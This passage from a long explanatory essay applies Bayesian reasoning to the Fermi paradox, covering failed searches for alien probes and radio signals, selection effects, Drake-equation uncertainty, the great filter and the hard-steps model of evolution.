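- A search with a 1 per cent detection probability leaves 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.5), or 49.7 per cent.
- A search that cannot succeed leaves 50 per cent.

A failed search multiplies the odds of presence by 1 − *d*. This factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a failed search if civilisations are present divided by its probability if they are absent. The factor is the same whatever the prior, but the conclusion still depends on the prior. After the same search with a 90 per cent detection probability (*d* = 0.9), someone who began 99 per cent sure of presence should be 91 per cent sure, and someone who began 1 per cent sure should be 0.1 per cent sure.

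When searches are independent, their chances of missing a signal multiply. Three failed searches, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a civilisation if it exists, reduce even odds of its existence to odds of one to eight. But if all three used a telescope too weak to pick up the signal, the second and third failures add nothing to the first.

A search that would probably miss a single object can still be good evidence that there aren't many. If a search has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given object, and the chances are independent, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of 500. Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence against there being 500 objects, but only weak evidence against there being one.

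The detection probability also depends on what we assume is there. Suppose we give 50 per cent to nobody being present, 25 per cent to a probe that our search is certain to find and 25 per cent to a probe that it cannot find. A failed search rules out the findable probe, so the probability that nobody is present rises to 67 per cent and the probability of the unfindable probe rises to 33 per cent. The unfindable probe is now more probable than before the search, but still half as probable as nobody being present.

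Weak searches are still worth doing. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, recall a reviewer who dismissed an early, insensitive attempt to detect neutrinos from the Sun. He compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. They reply that the first people to try this did learn something about the cosmos, though they would have been wrong to conclude that there was no Moon.

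### Settlers on Earth

Crawford holds that a lack of evidence is evidence of absence only once we have searched all the relevant places and kinds of signal, and he thinks we are far from having done so. Open settlement of the Earth today is the clearest exception. If we start by giving it a 50 per cent probability, seeing no settlers lowers that to 0.01 per cent, even if we allow one chance in 10,000 that eight billion people would overlook them.

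Crawford extends this to the past, and thinks that we could not have missed the colonisation of a planet in the Solar System even if it happened long ago. That is right for settlers who took over the Earth and stayed, but too strong for settlers who left. If the rocks would keep no record of the brief, ancient settlement that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe, we would have almost no chance of detecting it, so our failure to find it is almost no evidence against it.

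Visitors might also come without settling. Wright and colleagues point out that the usual argument from Hart's Fact A assumes that any spacecraft arriving here would lead to permanent settlement, and that humans on Earth are a counterexample. Aircraft have been able to take us across the Earth in days for decades, yet most spots on Earth show no obvious sign of us. The comparison makes it plausible that a civilisation could travel everywhere without leaving obvious signs everywhere. It gives less support to the idea that a large population could go unnoticed, since an observer who looked at the whole Earth would find us at once.

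### Probes in the Solar System

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, applied Bayes' rule to the search for uncrewed probes 1 to 10 metres across, which they took to be a realistic size for interstellar exploration. They excluded deliberately camouflaged probes. For each place, they set the detection probability equal to the fraction of it that we have searched at a high enough resolution to see an object of that size. If the images are too coarse, this probability is zero however many we take.

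The table gives their estimates of the share examined. The last column applies the formula above with their assumption of even odds before the search.

| Place | Share examined finely enough | Remaining chance of a probe, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70 to 100% | 0 to 23% |
| Moon | At most 50% | At least 33% |
| Mars | At most 10% | At least 47% |
| Lagrange points, asteroid belt, Kuiper belt | At most 0.1% | Just under 50% |

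(The Lagrange points are places where the gravity of two bodies lets a spacecraft hold its position with little fuel. The Kuiper belt is a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune.)

These shares are informed judgements rather than measurements. The figure for Earth allows for caves, jungles, deserts and the ocean surface, which nobody has searched thoroughly, but the deep ocean and underground are much less explored. The figure for the Moon relies mainly on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which can photograph the surface at a resolution of half a metre.

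The share of a surface that we have photographed is an upper limit on the chance that we would have recognised a probe there. The true chance is probably lower. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu admit that a 10-metre spacecraft and a 10-metre boulder would look much the same in such photographs, and suggest looking for unexpected temperatures or unusual minerals instead.

The prior of even odds for each place is harder to defend. The table covers six places, counting the Lagrange points as one. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of containing a probe, the chance of at least one probe among them would have been 98 per cent before anyone looked. Someone who initially put the chance of a probe on the Moon at 1 per cent would lower it to 0.5 per cent after a search of half the surface found nothing. The estimates of how much we have searched are more useful than the probabilities that Haqq-Misra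 and Kopparapu calculate from them.

They expected their figure for the Moon to improve as the orbiter continued mapping. But photographs count as a search only once a person or program has examined them for artefacts. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) still listed examining the orbiter's images as the easiest low-cost first step. If the images covered the whole Moon and examining them would reveal half of all probes, the detection probability would be 50 per cent, the same as the upper limit from 2011.

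Most of the Solar System has never been observed at high resolution, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible searches. The review proposes surveys of the Lagrange points and of asteroids that share the Earth's orbit, where a probe could watch us for a long time. One of the Lagrange points near the Moon is never visible from Earth, so searching it requires a spacecraft. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes the search for nearby probes as the least explored part of SETI research, because it often depends on very expensive missions. A study of photographic plates from the 1950s produced two preliminary candidates, which are not yet evidence of anything artificial. There is therefore no good reason to raise the 2011 limit of 0.1 per cent by much for the asteroid belt and beyond.

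Such a small share matters more if there are many probes. In Crawford's generous example, 4,500 probes reached the Solar System over its history. If they were scattered at random, all survived, and we had examined 0.1 per cent of the possible hiding places well enough to recognise a probe, we would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If we had examined only 0.01 per cent, the chance would be 36 per cent. Our failure so far is some evidence against thousands of intact probes in places we can inspect, but almost none against a handful. Most of Crawford's probes would be at least hundreds of millions of years old, so many might now be buried or in pieces. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) therefore considers searching lunar soil for microscopic fragments of technology.

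Astronomers can also apply Bayes' rule to a single object. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) does so for an interstellar comet, using China's 500-metre radio telescope. It starts with a small prior probability that the comet carries a radio transmitter. The probability of detecting a transmitter rises with its power, and the analysis accounts for the range of frequencies the telescope covered. It also includes null results from the Allen Telescope Array in California. The result applies only to transmitters, because a radio search has no chance of detecting a silent probe.

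### Signals from other stars

For radio signals, the estimate of how much we have searched depends even more on what we count as the search space. Wright and colleagues describe this space as a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions. Three give the transmitter's position, and the others are sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, how often the signal repeats and polarisation. Their haystack has these boundaries:

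- all directions, out to about 33,000 light-years
- frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz
- bandwidths up to 20 megahertz
- signals that repeat at least once a year
- transmitters at least as strong as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, with an effective power of about 10¹³ watts

Effective power is the power a transmitter would need to produce an equally strong signal if it radiated equally in all directions. Arecibo's radar used only about a megawatt but concentrated it into a narrow beam.

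The major searches up to 2018 covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this haystack. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, they would have covered about 8,000 litres, which is between the volumes of a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. In 2010, Jill Tarter and colleagues compared the search to dipping a single glass into the sea. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), their estimate of the fraction searched ranged from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether transmitters last a century or three billion years.

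The fraction has since grown quickly but is still tiny. *A SETI Survey of the Vela Region using the Murchison Widefield Array* (2020) reports that a single survey with an Australian telescope covered about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the haystack. That is more than 30 times the total for all the searches Wright and colleagues listed, and it corresponds to about 270,000 litres of sea. Not every new survey adds as much. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) describes a planned survey with the Allen Telescope Array that will cover about as much as the largest earlier search with the same telescope.

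These fractions can't serve as detection probabilities in Bayes' rule, because they give equal weight to every part of the haystack, including the empty space between stars, where we have no particular reason to expect a transmitter. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) makes this objection and adds that the measure heavily favours high frequencies. The choice of boundaries matters as much. The volume of the haystack grows with the fifth power of its outer distance, so halving that distance makes it 32 times smaller.

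A Breakthrough Listen search of 692 nearby stars covered only 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the total search space. But it was essentially complete for continuous, narrowband transmitters near those stars that had at least half of Arecibo's effective power and a frequency between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz. It could not have ruled out one-megawatt beacons spaced about a light-year apart and radiating in all directions.

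Wright and colleagues wanted to correct the idea that decades of listening had strengthened the Fermi paradox. They also warned against the opposite error of thinking that there is too much to search for anyone ever to find a signal. We would need a complete search only to prove that there are no signals, and we may find one early if there are many.

### Six million stars

Another way to measure progress is to count the stars a search has covered. Cooper (2026), in *Are aliens running out of places to hide?*, reported that astronomers may already have scanned millions more stars than they thought, because a radio telescope pointed at one star also picks up signals from all the other stars in its field of view.

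Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, re-estimated the number of stars in two Breakthrough Listen surveys. An earlier count from the Gaia satellite's catalogue found 288,315, but Gaia misses faint and distant stars. Using a model of the Galaxy, Mason and colleagues estimated that 1,229 of the telescope fields contained 6,182,364 stars.

The "rule of three" converts the number of stars searched into an upper limit on the fraction that have transmitters. If a fraction *f* of stars has a transmitter that the search would detect, the chance of finding none among *n* stars is about e raised to the power −*fn*, which falls to 5 per cent when *fn* is about 3. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about 3/*n*, or one star in 100,000 for the 301,472 stars searched within about 8,000 light-years. If the true fraction were higher, the searches would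 have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the true fraction is below the limit, which would also require a prior.

The limit applies only to very strong transmitters that are always on and transmit at the observed frequencies. To be detected at that distance, a transmitter would need about 5,000 times Arecibo's effective power. The limit covers all six million stars only for transmitters with about 100,000 times Arecibo's effective power. For a transmitter ten times as strong as Arecibo, the new method finds only 1,828 stars within range of the larger telescope, fewer than the Gaia count. The reassessment greatly improves the limits on powerful beacons but does little for modest ones.

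Even for powerful beacons, the limit is far too weak to rule out an inhabited Galaxy. In Crawford's optimistic example, one star in a hundred million has a civilisation now. If each ran a beacon strong enough for us to detect across the Galaxy, we would find, on average, 0.06 of them in a search of six million stars. The chance of finding none would be 94 per cent, so a failed radio search is very weak evidence against such a Galaxy.

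The assumption that transmitters are always on is just as important. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) concludes that fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light-years has an always-on transmitter that his search could detect. His formula multiplies the fraction of stars with transmitters by the share of time each one points at us. If that share is 1 per cent, the limit weakens to about one star in 160.

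Many kinds of signal also remain largely unsearched. Most radio searches look for signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, which no known natural source produces. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) looks for broader emission, but natural sources produce plenty of this, so the search has to rule them out one by one. According to Cooper's report, the millimetre and submillimetre radio bands are still almost completely unexplored.

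### Should we have heard from anyone yet?

In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) ask whether a signal from another civilisation should have reached us. Their model covers about two million stars within 500 light-years. Each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilisation can send and receive signals. A planet can also return to an earlier stage, for example when a civilisation destroys itself.

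Earth has been in its Space Age for about 65 years. For us to have heard from a planet 300 light-years away, it must have been in its own Space Age at some time between 365 and 300 years ago. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the chances that each planet met this condition, the probability of at least one contact is

1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃)…

In one example based on Earth's history, Spahn and Teufl assume that one star in five has a habitable planet, that life takes about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age and that a Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average. The resulting contact probability is 23 per cent within 500 light-years and 5 per cent within 300.

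Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. In the example, a civilisation leaving its Space Age has a 10 per cent chance of falling back to primitive life. Otherwise it falls back only to the intelligent stage, from which it has a 90 per cent chance of rising again and a 10 per cent chance of falling back to primitive life. A planet that reaches the Space Age once will therefore reach it about five times on average before it returns to primitive life. If both 10 per cent risks are cut to 1 per cent, the average rises to about 50 times, and Spahn and Teufl's upper bound on the contact probability reaches 100 per cent. Shortening the average Space Age to a century then lowers the bound to 43 per cent.

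Spahn and Teufl drew 100,000 combinations of values at random from wide ranges, since nobody knows the right ones. With habitable planets around 60 per cent of stars, the median contact probability was under 0.42. It was under 0.06 when they kept only histories like the Earth's, in which the Space Age begins after about 4.5 billion years and lasts 100 to 10,000 years. Averaged over habitable shares from 10 to 60 per cent, these limits were 0.213 for all combinations and 0.034 for Earth-like histories. The two conclude that if Earth is typical, it is probably no paradox that we haven't heard from anyone.

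The medians are weaker support for this than they look. In the full set of combinations, most contact probabilities lie near one end of the range or the other. How surprising silence is depends on the average probability, which can then be much higher than the median. If 55 per cent of scenarios gave a contact probability of 2 per cent and the other 45 per cent made contact certain, the median would be 2 per cent and the average 46 per cent. The answer also depends on the limits set in the simulations, which cap the average Space Age at 10,000 years and exclude civilisations more than 500 light-years away. Doubling that distance would include eight times as many stars.

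Another assumption works in the opposite direction. The model assumes that we have listened in every direction, almost continuously, since the 1960s, and so would have received any signal that arrived. We have covered little of the radio search space, so our real chance of noticing a signal is much lower. That makes silence even less surprising, and supports Spahn and Teufl's conclusion better than the medians do.

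Their result can explain why we have detected no signals, but it leaves open why nobody has come here. The model contains no probes or settlers and covers only transmissions made during one 65-year window for each planet. A civilisation that died out a billion years ago therefore has no effect on the result, though its probes could have reached the Solar System.

### Seeing only what lets us exist

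The use of Bayes' rule so far assumes that we would be here to search whether or not other civilisations existed. That assumption is false for settlers who would have stopped us from evolving, because we could only ever observe an Earth that nobody had taken over. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers.

In a busy Galaxy, settlers might take over 999 of every 1,000 habitable planets before anything like us could evolve there. An unsettled planet picked at random would be strong evidence that we did not live in such a Galaxy, but we did not pick the Earth at random. We could only have evolved on a planet that the settlers missed, so we would find our own planet unsettled whether the Galaxy was busy or empty. On this reasoning the likelihood ratio is one, and Hart's observation that nobody has settled here is no evidence that nobody exists.

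Crawford thinks that if civilisations have been common, it is odd that life on Earth has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference, and that this makes the Fermi paradox compelling. The selection effect offers an answer, since anyone able to wonder about this must live on a planet with such a history.

However, the effect applies only to visitors who would have prevented us from existing. A probe in the asteroid belt or an abandoned base on the Moon would have done us no harm, so failing to find one is ordinary evidence, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Settlers who arrived within the last 5,000 years would have met people able to write about them, but that period is only about a millionth of the Earth's history.

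Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Kipping considers two of the main rules. One, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers who actually exist. Kipping applies it to his model of probes spreading between galaxies. Even if the probes have filled 99.999 per cent of the universe, an infinite universe will still contain unfilled regions, and all observers like us will live there. We would find ourselves in an unfilled region whether nearly all of the universe was full or nearly none. Kipping concludes that, under this rule, we can infer little from our existence alone about how much of the universe is full.

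That conclusion depends on whom we count as an observer. In Kipping's model, filled regions contain no observers of the relevant class. This is reasonable if they are filled with mindless machines, but Hart had settlers in mind, who would presumably be observers too. If we count them, and they outnumber beings like us by a million to one, then a random observer in a busy universe has only one chance in a million of living on an unsettled home planet. Our situation would then be strong evidence against a busy universe, and the self-sampling assumption would support Hart.

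The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Suppose that in an empty Galaxy, civilisations arise on one habitable planet in a billion and never settle any others. In a busy Galaxy, they would arise on one in a million if left alone, but settlers reach 90 per cent of the planets first. For every billion habitable planets, the empty Galaxy has one civilisation like ours, which evolved undisturbed on its home planet, and the busy Galaxy has 100. The assumption therefore favours the busy Galaxy by 100 to one. If settlers reach 99.9 per cent of the planets first, each Galaxy has one such civilisation per billion planets, and the assumption favours neither.

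Kipping does the same calculation for the whole universe. He assumes that beings like us arise in proportion to *λ*, the rate at which galaxies launch spreading probes, because both depend on how easily technology evolves. They can arise only in the unfilled fraction of the universe, which is e raised to the power −*kλ*, where *k* combines the speed of the probes, the density of galaxies and the time available. The number of observers is then proportional to

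*λ* e^(−*kλ*)

This weight is greatest when *kλ* = 1, which makes the universe about 63 per cent full. At lower launch rates few civilisations arise, and at higher rates there is too little room left for them. The peak is fairly broad. A universe that is 10 per cent full gets about a quarter of the maximum weight, while one that is 99.9 per cent full gets about a fiftieth.

Under the self-indication assumption, then, an unsettled Earth can be compatible with a universe in which settlers are common, contrary to Hart's argument. Kipping adds that if spreading probes were impossible, the assumption would favour a universe crowded with civilisations, which seems to conflict with the silence we observe. He sees this conflict as tacit support for something that suppresses observers. Spreading probes would do that, though he grants that other mechanisms could too. The silence is the weak point in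 this argument because, as Kipping notes, we have searched very little of the range of places and signals we could search, and a crowded universe whose inhabitants rarely send strong signals could look much like the one we see.

Versions of the rule that count moments of experience instead of observers also have to include the future. Kipping's rough calculation suggests that they too favour high launch rates, in which case the probes would fill the rest of the universe soon on cosmic timescales. He does not rely on this result, because his model leaves out the ageing of stars and the decline in star formation. He also says that no definitive theory of this kind of reasoning exists. Until one does, how strongly an unsettled Earth implies an empty Galaxy depends partly on a philosophical choice that observations cannot settle.

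## The first answer: no one is there

The searches so far would have missed most kinds of civilisation, so their failure is only weak evidence that the Galaxy is empty. The case for absence rests mainly on how probable an empty Galaxy was before anyone searched. That depends on the chance that a given star produces a civilisation, which nobody knows. Many people put the probability of an empty Galaxy near zero because even a one-in-a-million chance per star would give 100,000 civilisations among 100 billion stars. But if the chance is one in a trillion, most galaxies like ours have no civilisation, and we live in one of the exceptions.

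### Why best guesses mislead

Estimates of the number of civilisations usually come from multiplying best guesses for each factor in the Drake equation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this method creates the paradox because it treats every guess as certain.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that life starts easily and the Galaxy holds a million other civilisations, and a 90 per cent chance that life starts so rarely that we are the only one. The mean number of other civilisations is then 100,000. Someone who knew only the mean would be astonished to find nobody, even though that is the most likely outcome.

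Sandberg and colleagues use a less lopsided example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, which gives 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. If each factor were exactly 0.1, the chance of an empty Galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they draw each factor at random from its range, the mean is still 100, but the Galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. In half of the draws, the expected number of civilisations is below nine. The mean stays high because the expected number exceeds 1,000 in about 2 per cent of draws, and these draws contribute about two-fifths of the mean.

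### A range for every factor

For its main calculation, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" replaces each factor in the Drake equation with a range of values that reflects current scientific knowledge. For all but one factor, the value is equally likely to fall in any tenfold interval within the range.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
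| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those on which life appears | From nearly 0 to 1 (see below) |
| Fraction of those on which intelligence appears | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The exception is the origin of life. If life starts at a rate *λ* per unit of volume and time, in a volume *V* of suitable chemicals over a time *t*, it appears on a fraction 1 − e^(−*λVt*) of habitable planets. The time could be anything from ten million years, if life can begin only in some rare geological period, to ten billion. The volume is uncertain by a factor of at least 10^20, since life may need a thin film of concentrated chemicals near a source of heat rather than a whole ocean. The rate is the most uncertain. If large molecules have to come together by chance, the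 wait grows exponentially with their size, so even modest uncertainty about the size makes the rate enormously uncertain.

Sandberg and his co-authors put the combined uncertainty at 200 factors of ten or more. They represent it by a bell curve over the logarithm of *λVt*, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten. The centre is optimistic about life, but the width matters more. Under this curve, life probably arises either on most habitable planets or on almost none. The probability is 50 per cent for more than one origin per planet, 42 per cent for fewer than one per ten billion planets, and 8 per cent for the range in between.

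With these ranges, the mean number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, these probabilities fall only to 41 and 32 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues also repeated the calculation without their own ranges, drawing each factor at random from other people's published guesses. That gave 30 per cent for the Galaxy and 10 per cent for the observable universe.

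The 52 per cent refers to civilisations that are detectable now, but civilisations that have since died out could also have visited us. The same ranges give a probability of about 44 per cent that the expected number of civilisations ever to have arisen in the Galaxy, over ten billion years, is below one. The calculation therefore makes it quite plausible that no other civilisation has ever existed in the Galaxy to visit us, though less plausible than the 52 per cent suggests.

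### What the failure to find anyone adds

The next step is to update these probabilities on what we have failed to see.

| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet taken into account | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
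| No permanent settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The first two observations hardly matter, because the searches were so limited. The last matters a great deal only if, as Hart assumed, a civilisation with enough time would have settled here for good. Suppose instead that an inhabited Galaxy had an even chance of leaving our region unsettled. Finding no settlement here then halves the 48 per cent probability that others exist to 24, and after rescaling, the probability that we are alone is 52 / (52 + 24), or 68 per cent.

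The update also affects the factors unequally. Depending on the observation, the median fraction of planets with life drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by about half at most. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and hardly any evidence that civilisations are short-lived. That would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

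### How wide should the range be?

Assuming a very wide range for the average wait for life guarantees a good chance of an empty Galaxy, which is the obvious objection to doing so, but a narrow range just as surely rules out that result. Spahn and Teufl let the average wait vary only from a million to ten billion years, so their model cannot represent a universe in which life takes 10³⁰ years to appear.

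Current science does not settle how narrow the range should be, and the disagreement is a reason to keep it wide. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) reports that whether life is rare or inevitable is still in dispute. The biochemist Alexander Oparin, one of the founders of the field, saw life's origin as "a completely regular phenomenon", while others think it needed conditions that could easily not have occurred. *A Physics Model for Origin of Life* (2025) treats it as an abrupt transition, like ice turning to water, and arrives at a probability so small that for humankind "the universe is a lonely place". However, a single model is weak support for that probability while the chemistry remains unsolved.

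The physicist Max Tegmark proposed treating every factor of ten as equally probable, with no lower limit. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objects that this makes evidence useless. The number of possible states of the observable universe suggests a lower limit of about 10 to the power −10¹²² for the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet. If probability is spread evenly over that many factors of ten, the prior probability that anyone else exists in the observable universe is about 10⁻¹²². No signal could convince someone who started with that prior, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more probable explanation.

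Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If there are *n* independent conditions, each with an even chance, the probability *p* of intelligence is 2⁻ⁿ. Ten conditions give about one in a thousand, and 100 give about 10⁻³⁰. If we do not know whether *n* is nearer to ten or to ten thousand, we should spread our belief over the factors of ten in *n* rather than in *p*. Lacki does this with a prior that is flat in

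ln(1 − ln *p*)

There are about 10²¹ rocky planets in the observable universe, so other civilisations are likely to exist only if *p* is above roughly 10⁻²¹. On Lacki's scale, the range from 1 down to 10⁻²¹ is 3.9 long. If the lower limit is based on the number of possible genomes, this range covers 18 per cent of the scale. A limit based on the states of the universe is far lower, which makes the scale 282 long and reduces the share to 1.4 per cent. Other assumptions raise the share to as much as 47 per cent.

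So Lacki leans towards isolation, but not confidently. The same formula gives a probability of about 15 per cent that our Galaxy contains another civilisation, if it has ten billion suitable planets. If any others exist, then, at least one is probably fairly near, which fits Lacki's conclusion that searching for probes from nearby societies is relatively effective.

### The great filter

A low chance of a civilisation per planet must come from some step, or several, that life rarely gets through. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the great filter in 1998. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) lists his nine steps:

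1. The right star system, with organic material and habitable planets
2. Reproductive molecules, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Intelligent animals that use tools
8. A civilisation advancing towards the ability to colonise space, which is where we are
9. A colonisation explosion

If the improbable steps are behind us, few or no other civilisations have reached our stage. If the improbable step is ahead, civilisations like ours may be common, but something such as nuclear war stops nearly all of them from spreading. Life need not be rare in this second case, although *The Great Filter hypothesis* concludes that it is extremely rare in both. A filter ahead of us would not rule out visits either, since probes can outlast the civilisations that sent them.

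Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom inferred that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 30 per cent chance that it is some later step in evolution, and a 10 per cent chance that it lies ahead of us. If we then found microbes on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth, we could rule out the first possibility. The other two would rise to 75 and 25 per cent, so our estimate of the danger ahead would more than double.

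In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) checked this reasoning with Bayes' rule. They used three probabilities: *r* that a planet develops primitive life, *s* that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours, and *q* that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. If the three are independent, finding microbes lowers the expected value of *q*, and finding a civilisation at our level lowers it much more. This holds whether the prior is flat in the probabilities or in their logarithms down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the three are always equal, because some universes favour complexity at every level and others at none, finding microbes raises the expected value of *q*.

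Verendel and Häggström consider that last prior too extreme but still find Hanson's intuition appealing. Their result shows that this intuition needs an assumption about how the steps are related, and they warn that all such conclusions are highly tentative.

### Hard steps

One argument tries to show from the Earth's history that the filter is behind us. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent observers took about five billion years to appear on Earth, and that the Sun's lifetime is about ten billion. He assumed that the pace of evolution has nothing to do with the physics of stars, so it would be odd if observers typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. They should typically take either much less time or much more. If they took much less, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If they took much more, most planets would never produce observers,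 and the few that did would usually need a large part of the time available. Our late arrival fits the second case, so Carter concluded that beings like us are rare.

He traced the delay to a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a later paper of his, a hard step is one that is against the odds within the time allowed. If there are *n* such steps, with average waits of *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, all much longer than the available time *T*, the chance of completing all of them in order is approximately

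*Tⁿ* / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ*)

Civilisations could be rare even if no single step towards them is extremely unlikely. If there are six steps, each taking 100 billion years on average, the chance of completing them all in five billion years is about one in 50 billion. On Prantzos's figure of one habitable planet every ten years, the Galaxy has produced about a billion such planets, so the chance of even one civilisation would be only about 2 per cent.

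The formula implies that on planets that succeed, each hard step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however hard it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average. This weakens a popular argument that life must start easily because it appeared so soon on Earth, since we could well see such an early start even if life almost never starts. With six hard steps and a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, the average wait for each step would be about 770 million years, and there would be a 37 per cent chance that the first took no more than 400 million.

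In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use the spacing to estimate the number of steps. The Earth probably has about 1.1 billion years left before it becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which suggests about four steps. The 400 million years before life appeared suggest about twelve. They take six as a cautious middle value. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous. The timing of cancers confirms the power law. The evidence from Earth is much weaker, because it consists of two intervals from one planet, while the cancer data come from millions of patients.

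### Loud civilisations and quiet ones

If the hard-steps formula is right, we have arrived strangely early. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Many small stars will last hundreds of times as long as the Sun or more, so most civilisations should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we are among the earliest 11 per cent or so of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, and among the earliest 1 per cent if planets can stay habitable for trillions of years.

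*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* proposes that humanity appeared early in the universe's history because civilisations like ours cannot arise in regions that "loud" civilisations already hold. Loud civilisations expand quickly, never stop, and visibly change the regions they take, so observers who see an empty sky must appear before loud civilisations reach them. By fitting this model to our date of arrival and the absence of visible loud civilisations, the paper estimates that they arise about once per million galaxies, expand at more than half the speed of light and already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Our civilisation would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

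Their most useful result for the question of visits to Earth concerns "quiet" civilisations, which don't expand. We don't see these, but if some fraction of them turn loud, the rarity of loud civilisations limits how many quiet ones there can be. We should expect even one other civilisation in the whole history of our Galaxy only if that fraction is below about one in 10,000. If civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect one to be active now only if the fraction is below one in ten million. By this argument, anyone who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of spreading to other galaxies should also think that nobody came before us in this one.

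The argument has several weak points. Our early arrival is not puzzling if planets of small stars cannot produce civilisations. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would require advanced life to follow a path close to the Earth's, when it might also arise in other settings, such as ocean worlds. They also assume that the zoo hypothesis is false, so their results are no evidence against it. The whole argument depends on the hard steps, which is one reason Kipping left them out of his simpler model of spreading probes.

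### Was the Earth not ready?

Carter could think of no reason for our arrival to have been delayed, so he rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Earth scientists can think of several reasons for a delay, and they concentrate on oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none for the first half of the Earth's history. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. On this view, we appeared soon after the planet became fit for us.

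They also question the evidence that particular steps were hard. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which suggests it was improbable, but there are two other explanations. The first lineage to make the step may have taken over the niche, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat it. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the conditions in which life began. Alternatively, the step may have happened several times, but all except one of the lineages died out.

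The amoeba *Paulinella* is a living example of how easily we could miss a second occurrence. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have learned of them.

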